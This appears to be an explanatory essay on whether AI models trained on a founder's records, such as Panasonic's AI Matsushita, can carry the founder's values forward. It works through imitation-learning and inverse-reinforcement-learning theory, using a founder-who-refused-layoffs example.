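# Can a model trained to imitate one leader's decisions carry that leader's values forward?

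## What is being built, and what would it mean to carry a leader's values forward?

An AI model of a leader is a program that answers questions as a particular founder or chief executive would. It is usually built on a language model, a system that has learned to write from a vast amount of other people's text. Companies adapt it using the leader's writings, speeches, recordings and messages. Most of these models stand in for someone too busy to meet everybody. A few are meant to keep a founder's way of thinking available after the founder has gone, and perhaps to guide the company's choices with it.

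Whether a model could carry a leader's values forward depends on what it has learned from the record. A person's values are what they are ultimately trying to bring about or protect, and how they weigh these aims when they conflict. A model might carry those forward, or it might reproduce only the leader's familiar behaviour, and it would be hard to tell which it had done while circumstances stay familiar. No one has yet tested a model of a leader across a real succession, so any answer has to draw on related evidence: the theory of imitation, experiments on language models, and what happened to founders' wishes in organisations that outlived them.

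### The models so far

The clearest case of a model meant to outlast its subject comes from Panasonic. Konosuke Matsushita founded the Japanese electronics company in 1918 and died in 1989. In November 2024, Panasonic Holdings announced an AI version of him, developed with the Matsuo Institute, an affiliate of the University of Tokyo. They built it from his writings, his speeches and more than 3,000 voice recordings, The Japan Times reported. Panasonic said it wanted to pass the founding vision to the next generation because fewer and fewer people who had learned from Matsushita directly remain. It also hoped to develop the clone further to help with business decisions. The demonstrations, however, featured gentler subjects. When asked whether living well means living long, the avatar advised remembering the spirit of youth, according to Fortune's *Japan’s ‘god of management’ has come back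 as an AI avatar* (2024).

The system's developers, 大西, 高岸 and colleagues (2025), explain in *「松下幸之助」再現 AIシステムの開発* that it chains four models, which recognise the user's speech, compose an answer, speak it in Matsushita's voice and animate his face. Eight people from Panasonic's corporate-history office and from PHP Institute, the publisher that supplied the texts, scored successive versions out of five. Between the first version and the improved one, historical accuracy rose from 2.70 to 3.90, and likeness to Matsushita, by which the team meant the presence of his characteristic wording, rose from 3.06 to 4.45. The other three criteria were the length of the answers, the sound of the voice and the speed of speech, so none of the five concerned decisions.

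In that paper, the team asked both versions of the model what matters most in management. The early version answered "enthusiasm", and the improved one answered "respect for people". Between the two versions, the developers had rewritten the instructions that the model reads before each question, so that they favoured sayings connected with ideas such as management philosophy and respect for people. They had also rebuilt the database of sayings, so the instructions may not explain the whole change, and the newer answer may well be truer to the man. Still, the model's answer about what Matsushita valued most changed when engineers changed the set-up.

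Panasonic has since described the project more modestly. A footnote in Panasonic's *Outside Director/UTokyo Professor × Group CTO* (2026) describes an AI "inspired by" Matsushita's philosophy and writings, which the company does not intend as a replica or representative of him. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of anyone using it for business decisions.

Meta's version of Mark Zuckerberg has a living subject and a different purpose. *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff*, a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, relies on unnamed people familiar with the work. They say Meta is training the character on Zuckerberg's mannerisms, tone and public statements, along with his recent thinking on company strategy, and will add his image and voice. The character could talk with employees and give them feedback, in the hope that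 they feel more connected to the founder. Zuckerberg is helping to train and test it. A separate "CEO agent" fetches information for him and does not imitate him. The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the character could reach 79,000 employees, and that staff at Uber have built a clone of their chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. The Meta project was at an early stage in April 2026, and no later news of it appears to have come out.

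Jeremy Allaire is the chief executive of Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the value of ordinary money. The Star's *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026) reports that he himself built a model to imitate him, because he wanted help with drafts. He used Claude, Anthropic's language model, and gave it his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He was impressed enough with the result to open the "Jeremy Allaire skill" to more than 1,000 employees, who can run an issue by it before they bring it to him.

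The model in use that comes closest to real business choices may be the "President AI" at Toridoll Holdings, which runs the Marugame Seimen noodle restaurants. It is modelled on the company's founder, Takaya Awata, and product developers already consult it, according to News On Japan's *Marugame Seimen Introduces President AI*. Awata calls it a sounding board and insists that the employee reaches the conclusion. Other firms are promoting longer-term uses. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) mentions Sensay, a start-up that plans to keep AI versions of departing employees on hand as consultants of a sort. A sponsored page, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *分人AI・未来望遠鏡が支援する「意思決定」 暗黙知の価値化と日本型産業エコシステムの再興* (2026), advertises a prototype from the Dentsu group that models a "founder's axis of judgement" as a standard for management decisions. Because the page is an advertisement,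 it is not evidence of how well the prototype works.

Demand for the doubles is uneven. Adam Dorrell, who runs the software company CustomerGauge, trained one on about two million words of his own content. He thought the result was like magic, but The Star reports that it never caught on with its intended users.

All of these models only advise, and companies have a legal reason not to give them formal power. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes a fund-services executive as saying that a bot cannot bear personal legal responsibility, as a director must. Some executives use digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult board discussions. At least one organisation, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has gone further and gave an AI board member a vote in 2025, though the AI was not modelled on a leader and the country's financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful.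 A founder's model with formal power is therefore conceivable, but even a model that only advises can influence decisions when it speaks in the founder's voice.

### Three ways to build one

Press reports tend to say that such a model was "trained on" someone's record. The phrase covers three different methods.

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Here each example would pair a description of a situation with the leader's decision. Training compares the model's output with the recorded decision and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that decision more probable. After enough of these adjustments, the model can answer in line with the recorded decisions without being given the record.

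A builder can also leave a general model's weights unchanged and prompt it with the leader's papers, or a digest of them, along with the question and an instruction to answer as that person. Allaire's agent probably works roughly this way, since "skill" is Anthropic's name for a package of instructions and files that Claude loads when a task calls for it, although The Star does not explain how the agent works. The method is cheap and easy to update, but a model can take in, and use well, only a limited amount of text at one time.

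Retrieval deals with that limit by searching the record first, as Panasonic's system does. To build it, 大西 and colleagues put Matsushita's old-fashioned phrasing into standard modern Japanese, removed duplicate sayings, and generated one question for each remaining saying to answer. For each user question, the system searches this database and passes the ten most relevant entries to a language model, which writes the reply. An earlier version fetched five, and reviewers found its answers short and abstract. The team did train a model on cleaned-up recordings of Matsushita to reproduce his voice, but the part of the AI Matsushita that composes his opinions looks them up in the database.

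This matters most for questions the leader never addressed. A simple search for the ten nearest passages still returns ten, even if none is closely related to the question, and the language model has to fill the gap with habits its original developer gave it. The same is true of a model that reads the whole record. Fine-tuning has this problem too, because a few hundred decisions add little to what the model already learned from everyone else. Builders can combine these methods, but that makes it even harder to tell which part of an answer came from the leader.

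### What an imitator learns from

A policy is a rule, explicit or learned, that gives an action for each situation. "Never borrow to pay a dividend" is a policy. So is the pattern of responses in a fine-tuned model, even if nobody could write it down. A policy is different from a value. A founder who never borrows might be protecting the company's independence, or might have had one bad experience with a bank.

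A demonstration is a recorded situation together with what the person did in it. Imitation learning means training a model to act as a demonstrator acted, and its simplest form, behavioural cloning, predicts the recorded action from the situation. Write the demonstrations as pairs $(s_1, a_1), \dots, (s_n, a_n)$, where $s$ is a situation and $a$ the action taken. Behavioural cloning then looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes

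$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

as large as possible, which amounts to giving high probability to what the leader actually did each time. No term in the sum stands for the leader's reason. If the model ends up with the reason as well, that is a by-product.

By this definition, the models described above contain surprisingly few demonstrations. Podcast interviews, speeches and collected sayings record how a leader talked. A speech by Matsushita on respect for people does not show what he did when respecting people meant giving something up. Circle's internal communications presumably include some real decisions, and the strategic thinking that goes into the Zuckerberg character may too, but no public account describes a model built mainly from a log of choices and the circumstances of each.

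Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. While the leader is alive, it need not grow large. Allaire can add last month's messages to his agent, and employees who doubt an answer can still ask him. The record of Matsushita's own words ended in 1989, and the questions Panasonic faces differ more from it every year. Succession adds a shift of its own, because leaders are no longer there to say that the model's answer was not what they meant.

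### Three standards of success

Suppose a board consults the model of its late founder and receives a recommendation. The board could mean at least three things by calling it a good one:

- It is what the leader would have done.
- It is what serves the leader's goals.
- It is what the leader would approve after learning the new facts.

People who talk about preserving a founder's judgement often don't distinguish between what the founder would have done, what serves the founder's stated goals, and what the founder would have approved with better information. This does little harm in ordinary times, but the three can differ. Suppose a newspaper owner's aim in life was for everyone in one town to have reliable local news. He loved print and rejected every proposal to give it up. After his death, nearly all the readers have moved to their phones, and printing is using up the money for reporters'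 salaries. It is easy to predict that he would have kept the presses running every day, as he always had, but closing them and hiring reporters would better serve his stated goal. If someone could have shown him the accounts, along with letters from the few hundred housebound readers who have nothing but the paper, he might have approved a weekly printed edition for them and given up the rest, a compromise he had never considered.

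Someone could object that the weekly edition only shows that his goals included more than he stated, so a full enough description of them would give the same answer as informed approval. That may be right in this case, but it is less clearly right when new facts change what a person cares about rather than just showing how to get it. Whether a model should follow its leader through such a change is a separate dispute.

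The standards also call for different tests. To test prediction, one can withhold some of the leader's past decisions from the model and see whether it reproduces them. Testing whether the model serves the leader's goals requires a statement of those goals from another source. Testing for informed approval requires asking the leader, or guessing what the leader would say. Toridoll's demonstration shows the difference between prediction and approval. Asked what customers expect from the restaurants, Awata spoke of the atmosphere of a noodle-making workshop, while the AI gave a longer answer about a "living udon experience" that customers could find nowhere else. The AI only partly predicted his words, but News On Japan reports that Awata said it had covered everything his own answer left out. He therefore approved of something he had not said. The demonstration was a single friendly question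 on television, and no one can run the same test with Matsushita.

The companies also want different things. A Circle employee who tries an idea on the agent before taking it to Allaire mainly wants to know what he will say. Panasonic wants to pass on a philosophy, which is closer to serving the founder's goals. Meta hopes its staff will feel connected to Zuckerberg, which could happen even if the AI character based on him failed all three standards.

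### The founder who refused layoffs

Suppose a founder runs a machine-tool company through ten recessions. In each one, orders collapse and rivals lay off workers, but the founder keeps everyone on. The record contains ten examples of the same decision and no explanation for it.

Either of two motives would explain why the founder kept paying staff through all ten recessions. The founder may have been loyal to the staff and believed that the company owed them their livelihoods even at a loss. Or the founder may have calculated that the company would need the same skills again after each recession, and that paying skilled machinists through a slump was cheaper than finding and training new ones. Both motives would have led to the same decision each time. The founder's speeches might not show which motive it was, since an employer with either one has good reason to tell the workforce that it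 is a family.

Then the founder dies, and the company automates. When the eleventh recession comes, machines can do the work, so the company will not need the staff even when orders return. Out of loyalty, it would still keep them, or at least retrain them and look for other work they could do. But keeping them is no longer thrifty, because the company would not have to pay to replace them later. The choice is realistic. Panasonic is cutting about 12,000 jobs while it reorganises around AI and data centres, according to News On Japan's *Panasonic Bets on AI as Data Centers Become New Growth Engine*, though nothing suggests that anyone has asked the AI Matsushita whether to keep the staff.

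A model that has cloned the ten decisions will probably recommend keeping everyone, because its record contains no other action. If the founder was loyal, that advice is right, but only because the founder's habit and motive still happen to agree. If the founder was counting costs, the model reproduces the habit without its purpose, and its advice will be just as fluent. The board cannot tell these cases apart by checking the model against the past, because it fits all ten recessions perfectly in both. How much the decisions alone could reveal about the motive can partly be calculated.

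## Why does an imitator fail when circumstances change?

A model that has learned to reproduce the founder's decisions in all ten recessions may still give bad advice in the eleventh. Part of the reason is that training pushes the model to give high probability to the leader's recorded actions. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, expresses this as a penalty of $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ for each demonstration, and training minimises the average penalty. The penalty is zero when the model gives the leader's action a probability of 100%, about 0.7 at 50%, and about 4.6 at 1%.

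The training objective averages the model's penalty over situations the leader faced. It does not penalise the model for what it would do in other situations, so a low average penalty is evidence only of how well the model imitates the leader in those the leader faced.

Circumstances can change for two reasons. If a company acts on the model's mistakes, it ends up in situations the leader would have avoided. The world can also change whatever the model does, as when machines take over the founder's workshop. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) calls a shift endogenous when the learner's actions cause it, and exogenous when the environment or the way of measuring it changes. Most of the classic theory deals with shifts caused by the model's own mistakes.

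### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Suppose a founder never borrowed, and after the founder's death the board does whatever the model recommends. In the third year, the model recommends a loan. The company now has interest to pay and a bank that wants a say in its plans. The record contains no decisions the founder made while the company was in debt, so the model's next recommendations are closer to guesses, and a wrong guess can put the company in a situation even less like those in the record.

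Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on how much damage this can do. Take a run of $T$ decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the imitator's error rate, meaning the chance that it departs from the leader's choice, averaged over the situations that the leader reaches. If $J$ stands for the expected total cost of following a policy, $\pi$ for the imitator and $\pi^*$ for the leader, then

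$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The proof follows the imitator and the leader side by side:

1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that the imitator departs from the leader at decision $t$, in the situations the leader reaches at that point. These chances average $\varepsilon$, so over the whole run they add up to $T\varepsilon$.
2. Until its first departure, the imitator is in the same situations as the leader. The chance that it has departed at least once by decision $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$.
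3. If the imitator has not departed before decision $t$, it can add cost there only by departing now, which contributes at most $\varepsilon_t$ to the expected cost. If it has already departed, assume the worst, which is an extra cost of 1.
4. The expected extra cost at decision $t$ is then at most $\varepsilon_t$ plus the chance of an earlier departure. By step 2, that comes to at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, which is no more than $T\varepsilon$.
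5. There are $T$ decisions, so the total extra cost is at most $T \times T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$.

If mistakes didn't affect later decisions, a model with an error rate of 0.01 would make one mistake in 100 decisions on average. The bound allows an extra loss of $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, which is the maximum possible loss over 100 decisions. The bound therefore gives no guarantee over 100 decisions for a model that agrees with the leader 99% of the time.

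In the worst case, an imitator with an average error rate of 0.01 on the leader's path can get all of 100 decisions wrong. It always gets the first decision wrong and would get the other 99 right if it stayed on that path, but the first mistake takes the company into a situation the record does not cover. In a milder case, the imitator has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each decision and cannot recover once it has made one. The probability that it has gone off course by decision $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, and adding these up gives about 37 bad decisions out of 100. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a model has to predict each item of a sequence from its own previous output. Their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100, even though a second mistake can cancel the first.

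*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) suggests reading $T$ as an effective horizon, which depends on how long one mistake can keep having effects. For a company, this may be a better value than the number of decisions. A poor answer about a slogan may not matter a month later, while a loan or the sale of a factory can shape decisions for decades. A model's mistake also affects later decisions only if people act on it. The models of leaders built so far only advise, so if the board rejects a loan the model recommends, that loan can't shape what the company faces next.

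### Asking the leader again

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in their 2011 paper. It gathers demonstrations in the places where the imitator's mistakes lead:

1. Train a first imitator on the leader's own record.
2. Let it make the decisions for a while, and note every situation that results.
3. Ask the leader what they would have done in each of those situations.
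4. Add the answers to the record, train a new imitator on all of it, and repeat.

If an early imitator takes on debt, the leader has to say how to run an indebted company, and the next imitator learns from the answer how to recover. Bagnell describes this effect in a racing game. A driver trained with plain behavioral cloning fell off the track three or four times a lap, however much training data it had. DAgger, using the same number of examples from the teacher, soon brought the falls close to zero.

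The improved bound depends on $u$, the most harm one wrong action can do if the leader takes over immediately afterwards. If the imitator starts a run and later hands control to the leader, delaying the handover by one decision increases the expected harm by at most $u$ times the chance that the imitator gets that decision wrong. Repeating this delay $T$ times turns a run controlled entirely by the leader into one controlled entirely by the imitator, so the total increase is at most $uT\varepsilon$. For 100 decisions and an error rate of 0.01, that is 1 when $u = 1$ and 5 when $u = 5$.

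This bound helps only if some policy available to the learner can do well in the situations the imitator reaches, because the error rate is measured there. DAgger also trains the imitator to recover from mistakes, but some business decisions can't be reversed. In those cases $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings back the earlier figure of 100.

Once the leader has died, step 3 is impossible. The record contains what the leader did in the situations they reached, but DAgger requires their answers in situations that only the imitator's mistakes produce. Former colleagues could answer instead, but the model would then learn from their idea of the leader. A living leader could provide some of these answers in advance by correcting the model in simulated futures of the company. As far as public accounts show, no company has tried this. The process would be slow, because the number of rounds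 the guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. The simulations would also cover only the futures that someone had thought of.

### When plain cloning is good enough

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the usual argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning with the logarithmic penalty above often does much better. They analyse whole runs of decisions and not single ones, and the idea is simplest for a leader who always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose the learner chooses from a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies and has $n$ complete runs by the leader. A candidate that tends to depart from the leader somewhere in a run will probably contradict at least one of the $n$ runs, and the learner can discard it. For any candidate that survives, the chance of departing at any point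 in a new run is at most about $\log|\Pi|/n$. Even if a departure ruins the whole run, it costs no more than $T$, so the expected extra cost is roughly

$$\frac{T \log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

This bound grows linearly with $T$, as DAgger's does at best, and it does not require anyone to question the leader. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, questioning the expert cannot improve on this result. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the cloned policy did not become relatively worse over longer runs.

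The result requires that the leader be consistent, that one shared policy cover every step of the run, that the set of candidates include the leader's actual policy, and that there be enough runs. The last condition is hard to satisfy here. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 recorded runs of 100 decisions, the expected extra loss is about 0.7, leaving constants aside. But a founder has only one career, and with $n = 1$ the same formula gives about 690, which is above the maximum possible loss of 100. One could treat each recession as a separate run, but even ten recessions would be too few, and the later ones took place in a company that the earlier ones had shaped.

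Later work has shown that imitation can require far more data when the other conditions fail. Foster and colleagues found that if the leader's choices are partly random, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of $T$, unless mistakes are recoverable. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers an expert whose demonstrations contain errors. Once the error rate exceeds about $1/T$, the data needed to learn from the record alone can grow exponentially with $T$. For a run of 100 decisions, that threshold is one error in a hundred, and few executives could claim to make fewer.

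It may be an even bigger problem if the model cannot represent the leader's policy exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors can then grow with the length of the run, and that in the worst case an efficient training method is unlikely to do much better. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested tasks with this kind of mismatch and found that cloning got much worse over longer runs, while DAgger declined less. Foster and colleagues had seen little such decline when the imitator could represent the expert's policy, so the paper suggests that the mismatch, more than a shortage of data, may be the main reason errors build up. In physical control, where actions such as steering vary continuously, errors can even grow exponentially, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*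 (2025) cites a proof that no change to the learning procedure alone avoids this. That matters more for robots than for a model that approves or rejects proposals.

All these bounds assume that the model works in the same world that produced the demonstrations. If the world changes, even unlimited data from the old one may not help, because two policies can agree everywhere in the old world and still disagree in the new one.

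### Learning from the wrong cue

An imitator can predict a leader's decisions from something that did not cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models that learn to drive from the same human. One is given images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the human's braking well, but only the model without the dashboard drives properly. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, which matched the recordings because the light and the braking always went together. When that model is driving, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it never gets the signal to start braking.

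To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues took standard control tasks and video games and added the expert's previous action to what the imitator could see. In the games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Imitators that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that didn't, or never did as well. In Pong, the imitator that saw the number was better at predicting expert moves it hadn't been trained on, but worse at playing.

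The same reversal appears in driving results that Wang and colleagues published from a realistic video game. A model that could see the car's recent path predicted driving data withheld from training better than one that could not, but it drove only about half as far. It also averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model, though both figures varied widely. Testing a model of a leader on past decisions withheld from training can likewise favour the wrong model, because the misleading cue is present in those decisions too.

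Company archives probably contain clues that predict a leader's decisions but played no part in them. Suppose a founder's staff could usually sense when the founder would refuse a deal, and stopped working on the paperwork. The files on refused deals would then be thin. A model could learn to refuse deals with thin files, and it would do well on cases held out from training. After the founder's death, nobody can sense a refusal coming, so the staff complete every file and the model approves every deal.

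A record of the leader's decisions isn't enough to tell which features of a situation caused them and which were only correlated with them. With $k$ features in each situation, there are $2^k$ possible sets of causes, which is more than a million for 20 features. The method of de Haan and colleagues trains a single policy that can act on any of these sets, then narrows them down in one of two ways. One is to ask the expert about the situations where the candidates disagree most, which takes far fewer questions than DAgger but still requires the expert to be alive. The other is to try the candidates out and keep those that score well. This requires a reward function, a numerical statement of the leader's goals, which is also difficult to work out from decisions.

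### Facts that never reached the record

The record may also leave out something the leader did act on. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) gives an example from drone footage of motorways, used to train self-driving cars. A car signals that it is about to pull out, and the driver behind slows down to make room, but the drone's camera does not pick up indicator lights. In the footage, the car ahead changes lane only when the one behind slows, so a careless learner could conclude that the car ahead will always wait. A self-driving car that relied on this could crash. The paper distinguishes what the demonstrator sees, what the recorder captures and what the imitator will see. When the recording loses information, even unlimited data may only narrow the demonstrator's policy to a range of possibilities.

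Founders often rely on such facts. Suppose a founder bought from any supplier unless he had heard privately that it was in financial trouble. In his day, 30% of all suppliers were in trouble, but 80% of those offering steep discounts were. He therefore refused 80% of steep discounts, and a model trained on his purchases learned to refuse them. Later, a new production method made steep discounts normal for healthy suppliers too. The model would still refuse them, and more data from the founder's time would only make it more confident.

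Bo and Ghassami propose a different target for the imitator. Let $s$ be the recorded situation and $u$ the hidden fact. Cloning predicts the leader's action using $P(u \mid s)$, which is how common the hidden fact was among situations like this one. Their target uses its overall frequency $P(u)$, so that the probability of action $a$ becomes

$$P\big(A^{(s)} = a\big) = \sum_u \mathbb{1}\{\pi^*(s,u) = a\}\,P(u).$$

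The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the leader would choose $a$ if they knew both $s$ and $u$, and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the leader's likely action if someone set the discount at random, so that it carried no information about the supplier. In the example, the founder would refuse 30% of the time, and the imitator should accept.

The hidden fact is missing from the record, so the imitator has to estimate these probabilities from traces that it left. Bo and Ghassami use two. One is the recorded situation a step earlier, $Z$. The other is a noisy measurement, $W$, such as a supplier's credit rating. If all the quantities fall into a limited number of categories, then

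$$P\big(A^{(s)}\big) = P_{A \mid Z,s}\,\big(P_{W \mid Z,s}\big)^{-1}\,P_W .$$

Each term on the right is a table of frequencies that one can count from the record: how often each action followed each earlier situation, how often each rating followed each earlier situation, and how common each rating was overall. The reliability of the ratings is unknown, but it affects both tables that involve $W$ and cancels out.

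The cancellation depends on strong assumptions. The two traces must be informative enough to distinguish the hidden conditions, and every kind of recorded situation must have occurred under each condition. The leader's policy must stay the same. The hidden condition must also remain about as common as before, since any change in its frequency can alter the answer. If the founder's information came from a remark at dinner and left no trace, the method does not work. Even when the method succeeds, it recovers the best single answer for someone who does not know the hidden fact, so the imitator in the example would also buy from the 30% of suppliers that the founder would have avoided.

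The method's most realistic test used hourly records of intensive-care patients. Bo and Ghassami treated blood lactate as the hidden fact and gave the imitator a noisy version of it. When they changed the mix of patients or the quality of the measurement, their method made fewer errors than two forms of cloning. But the data did not include the clinicians' treatment decisions, so the researchers generated the "expert" actions from a rule they wrote. How well the method would imitate a real person's judgement is still unknown.

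### A model that can stop

If the record does not settle what the leader would do, the model could decline to answer. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) presents SeqRejectron, a method that does this with guarantees. It first keeps every candidate policy that reproduces all the recorded decisions, then lets one of them act. A small panel of the others runs alongside it, and the model stops the first time any panel member would act differently.

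"Keep everyone" and "keep the people whose skills the company will need again" both fit the founder's decisions in the first ten recessions. If one policy is acting and the other is on the panel, they agree until the eleventh recession, when machines can do the work. Then they disagree, and the model stops. The board learns that it can't tell from the founder's decisions whether to keep workers whom machines could replace, which is more useful than the fluent guess it would otherwise have received.

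Goel and colleagues prove that if the leader is consistent and the leader's policy is among the candidates, the model will rarely stop in the old world, and in the new world it will do almost as well as the leader would have over the same steps, up to the point where it stops. Both shortfalls, measured against the largest possible cost of a run, shrink roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$ as the number of recorded runs $n$ grows. These results hold however the world changes, as long as the available actions and the costs stay the same.

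To choose the panel, the method needs to know which situations the leader would face in the new world. It therefore assumes a second set of records, which shows the situations the same expert encounters while acting there but not the expert's actions. A self-driving car company might have these records, such as dashcam videos from a new city. None exist for a dead founder who never ran the automated company. Goel and colleagues extend the method to cases where a different person supplies the second set, so a successor's records could replace the founder's. The guarantee then weakens to the extent that no single candidate policy can reproduce both people's choices.

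Stopping also has a drawback, because someone must take over whenever the model stops. Nothing limits how often that happens once conditions change, and after a large change the model may stop in nearly every run. In five simulated control tasks and games, Goel and colleagues changed the conditions and let a practical version of the method hand control to an expert already trained in the new ones. This recovered between 51% and 99.8% of the performance that plain cloning had lost, while the model stopped in at most about 6% of runs under the old conditions. A company without its founder has no such expert, so the decision would return to the board, which consulted the model because it wanted the founder's judgement.

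The method also works poorly when a changed situation looks familiar. In one test, a simulated walker was shoved once at the start. The situations that followed resembled the training data, and the method did not help. In an easy version of the game Freeway, the expert had taken the same action in every recorded situation. A panel of policies trained only to copy that record never disagreed, so the model never stopped. The leader likewise kept everyone in all ten recessions. A panel trained only to copy those decisions would recommend keeping everyone in the eleventh too, unless someone had deliberately added a policy based on the other motive.

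## Can a leader's goals be worked out from the decisions alone?

A board that doesn't trust a model that imitates the founder's decisions could try to infer the founder's goals from those decisions instead. If the board knew that the founder refused layoffs out of loyalty, it could work out what loyalty requires once machines do the work, even though no past decision covers that case. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way of attempting this by calculation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent is trained to collect as much reward as it can under a given reward function. The inverse problem is to find a reward function that would explain behaviour already observed.

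Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an idealised agent that always acts optimally, and worked out which reward functions fit what it does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their result. Let $R$ list the reward for being in each situation. Then $R$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

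$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

$P_a$ is a table of the chances that action $a$ leads from one situation to another, $P_\pi$ is the same table for the agent's own choices, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward next year counts compared with the same reward now. $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total reward the agent can expect from each situation onwards. The condition therefore means the agent could never gain by taking action $a$ once and then returning to its usual policy.

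A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently. Many other reward functions usually meet it too. As Amin and Singh point out, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, only changes the units. Differences of that kind between reward functions don't matter, but others are harder to dismiss.

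### Goals that leave no trace in behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a large family of changes to a reward function that never alter the best policy. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives each situation a number. Then change the reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ as follows:

$$\tilde R(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

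This is potential-based shaping. Over a long run the additions cancel, except for the very first term:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent's choices can't affect the situation it starts in, so the additions give it no reason to act differently.

For example, let $\Phi$ be a company's cash reserve in millions and $\gamma$ be 0.9. The founder builds the reserve from 0 to 10 in one year and spends it all in the next. The extra reward is $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$ in the first year and $0 - 10 = -10$ in the second, or $-9$ after discounting, so the total is zero. A founder who enjoyed watching the reserve grow and felt matching pain when it shrank would make the same decisions as one who felt neither.

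This ambiguity is harmless as long as the model is exactly as patient as the founder was. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the guarantee fails when the discount factor changes. If a less patient successor uses the shaped reward function with a discount factor of 0.5, the same two years bring an extra reward of $9 - 0.5 \times 10 = 4$. The model is then rewarded for building up cash and spending it again, although the founder may never have had a reason to do so.

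### When actions have new consequences

Two reward functions can also lead to all the same decisions in the old world and different ones in the new. The machine-tool founder who refused layoffs in ten recessions could be a loyal founder, who values the workers' livelihoods at 1, or a cost-counting founder, who values being able to fill orders after the recession at 1. Suppose that, on the same scale, keeping the staff through a recession subtracts 0.3 from the reward. Before automation, keeping the staff achieves both aims and laying them off achieves neither, so either founder keeps them. After automation, the machines can fill the orders either way, so only the loyal founder still keeps the staff.

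| | Value to a loyal founder | Value to a cost-counting founder |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation, keep the staff | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Before automation, lay them off | 0 | 0 |
| After automation, keep the staff | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| After automation, lay them off | 0 | 1 |

The two columns differ only after automation, so the board could not work out which one was right from decisions made in the old workshop, even if those decisions covered a thousand recessions.

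Skalse and Abate proved that even a small change in the world can make an inferred reward function badly wrong. Their result covers the usual mathematical models of how people choose, and applies when an observer infers a reward function in one world and uses it in another. If an action's consequences differ between the two worlds in even a single situation, some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour conflict in the new world as much as Skalse and Abate's measure allows.

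Suppose price cuts used to start a price war half the time and bring in new customers the other half. If the founder's reward function included a reward of a million for a price war and a penalty of a million for new customers, the two would cancel on average, so an observer could not rule them out from the founder's behaviour. But if the chance of a price war then rose to 51%, they would add up to an average reward of 20,000 per price cut, which could outweigh everything else the founder cared about. An observer who excludes absurd reward functions like this one can do much better than the worst case, but has to decide which are absurd using their own beliefs about what people want.

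Skalse and Abate also find that the remaining ambiguity is harmless under two common models of imperfect choice, provided the observer is right about how the person chooses and the consequences of actions and the discount factor stay the same. Any reward function that fits the person's decisions will then rank all possible policies in the same order as the true one.

### What ten refusals are worth

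The layoff example is simple enough to put numbers on. Say the board starts out thinking that loyalty and cost-counting are equally likely, and that a founder with either motive would refuse layoffs in a recession with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these probabilities once for each refusal:

$$\frac{P(\text{loyal} \mid \text{ten refusals})}{P(\text{counting} \mid \text{ten refusals})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.9}\right)^{10} = 1.$$

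After ten refusals the odds are still even.

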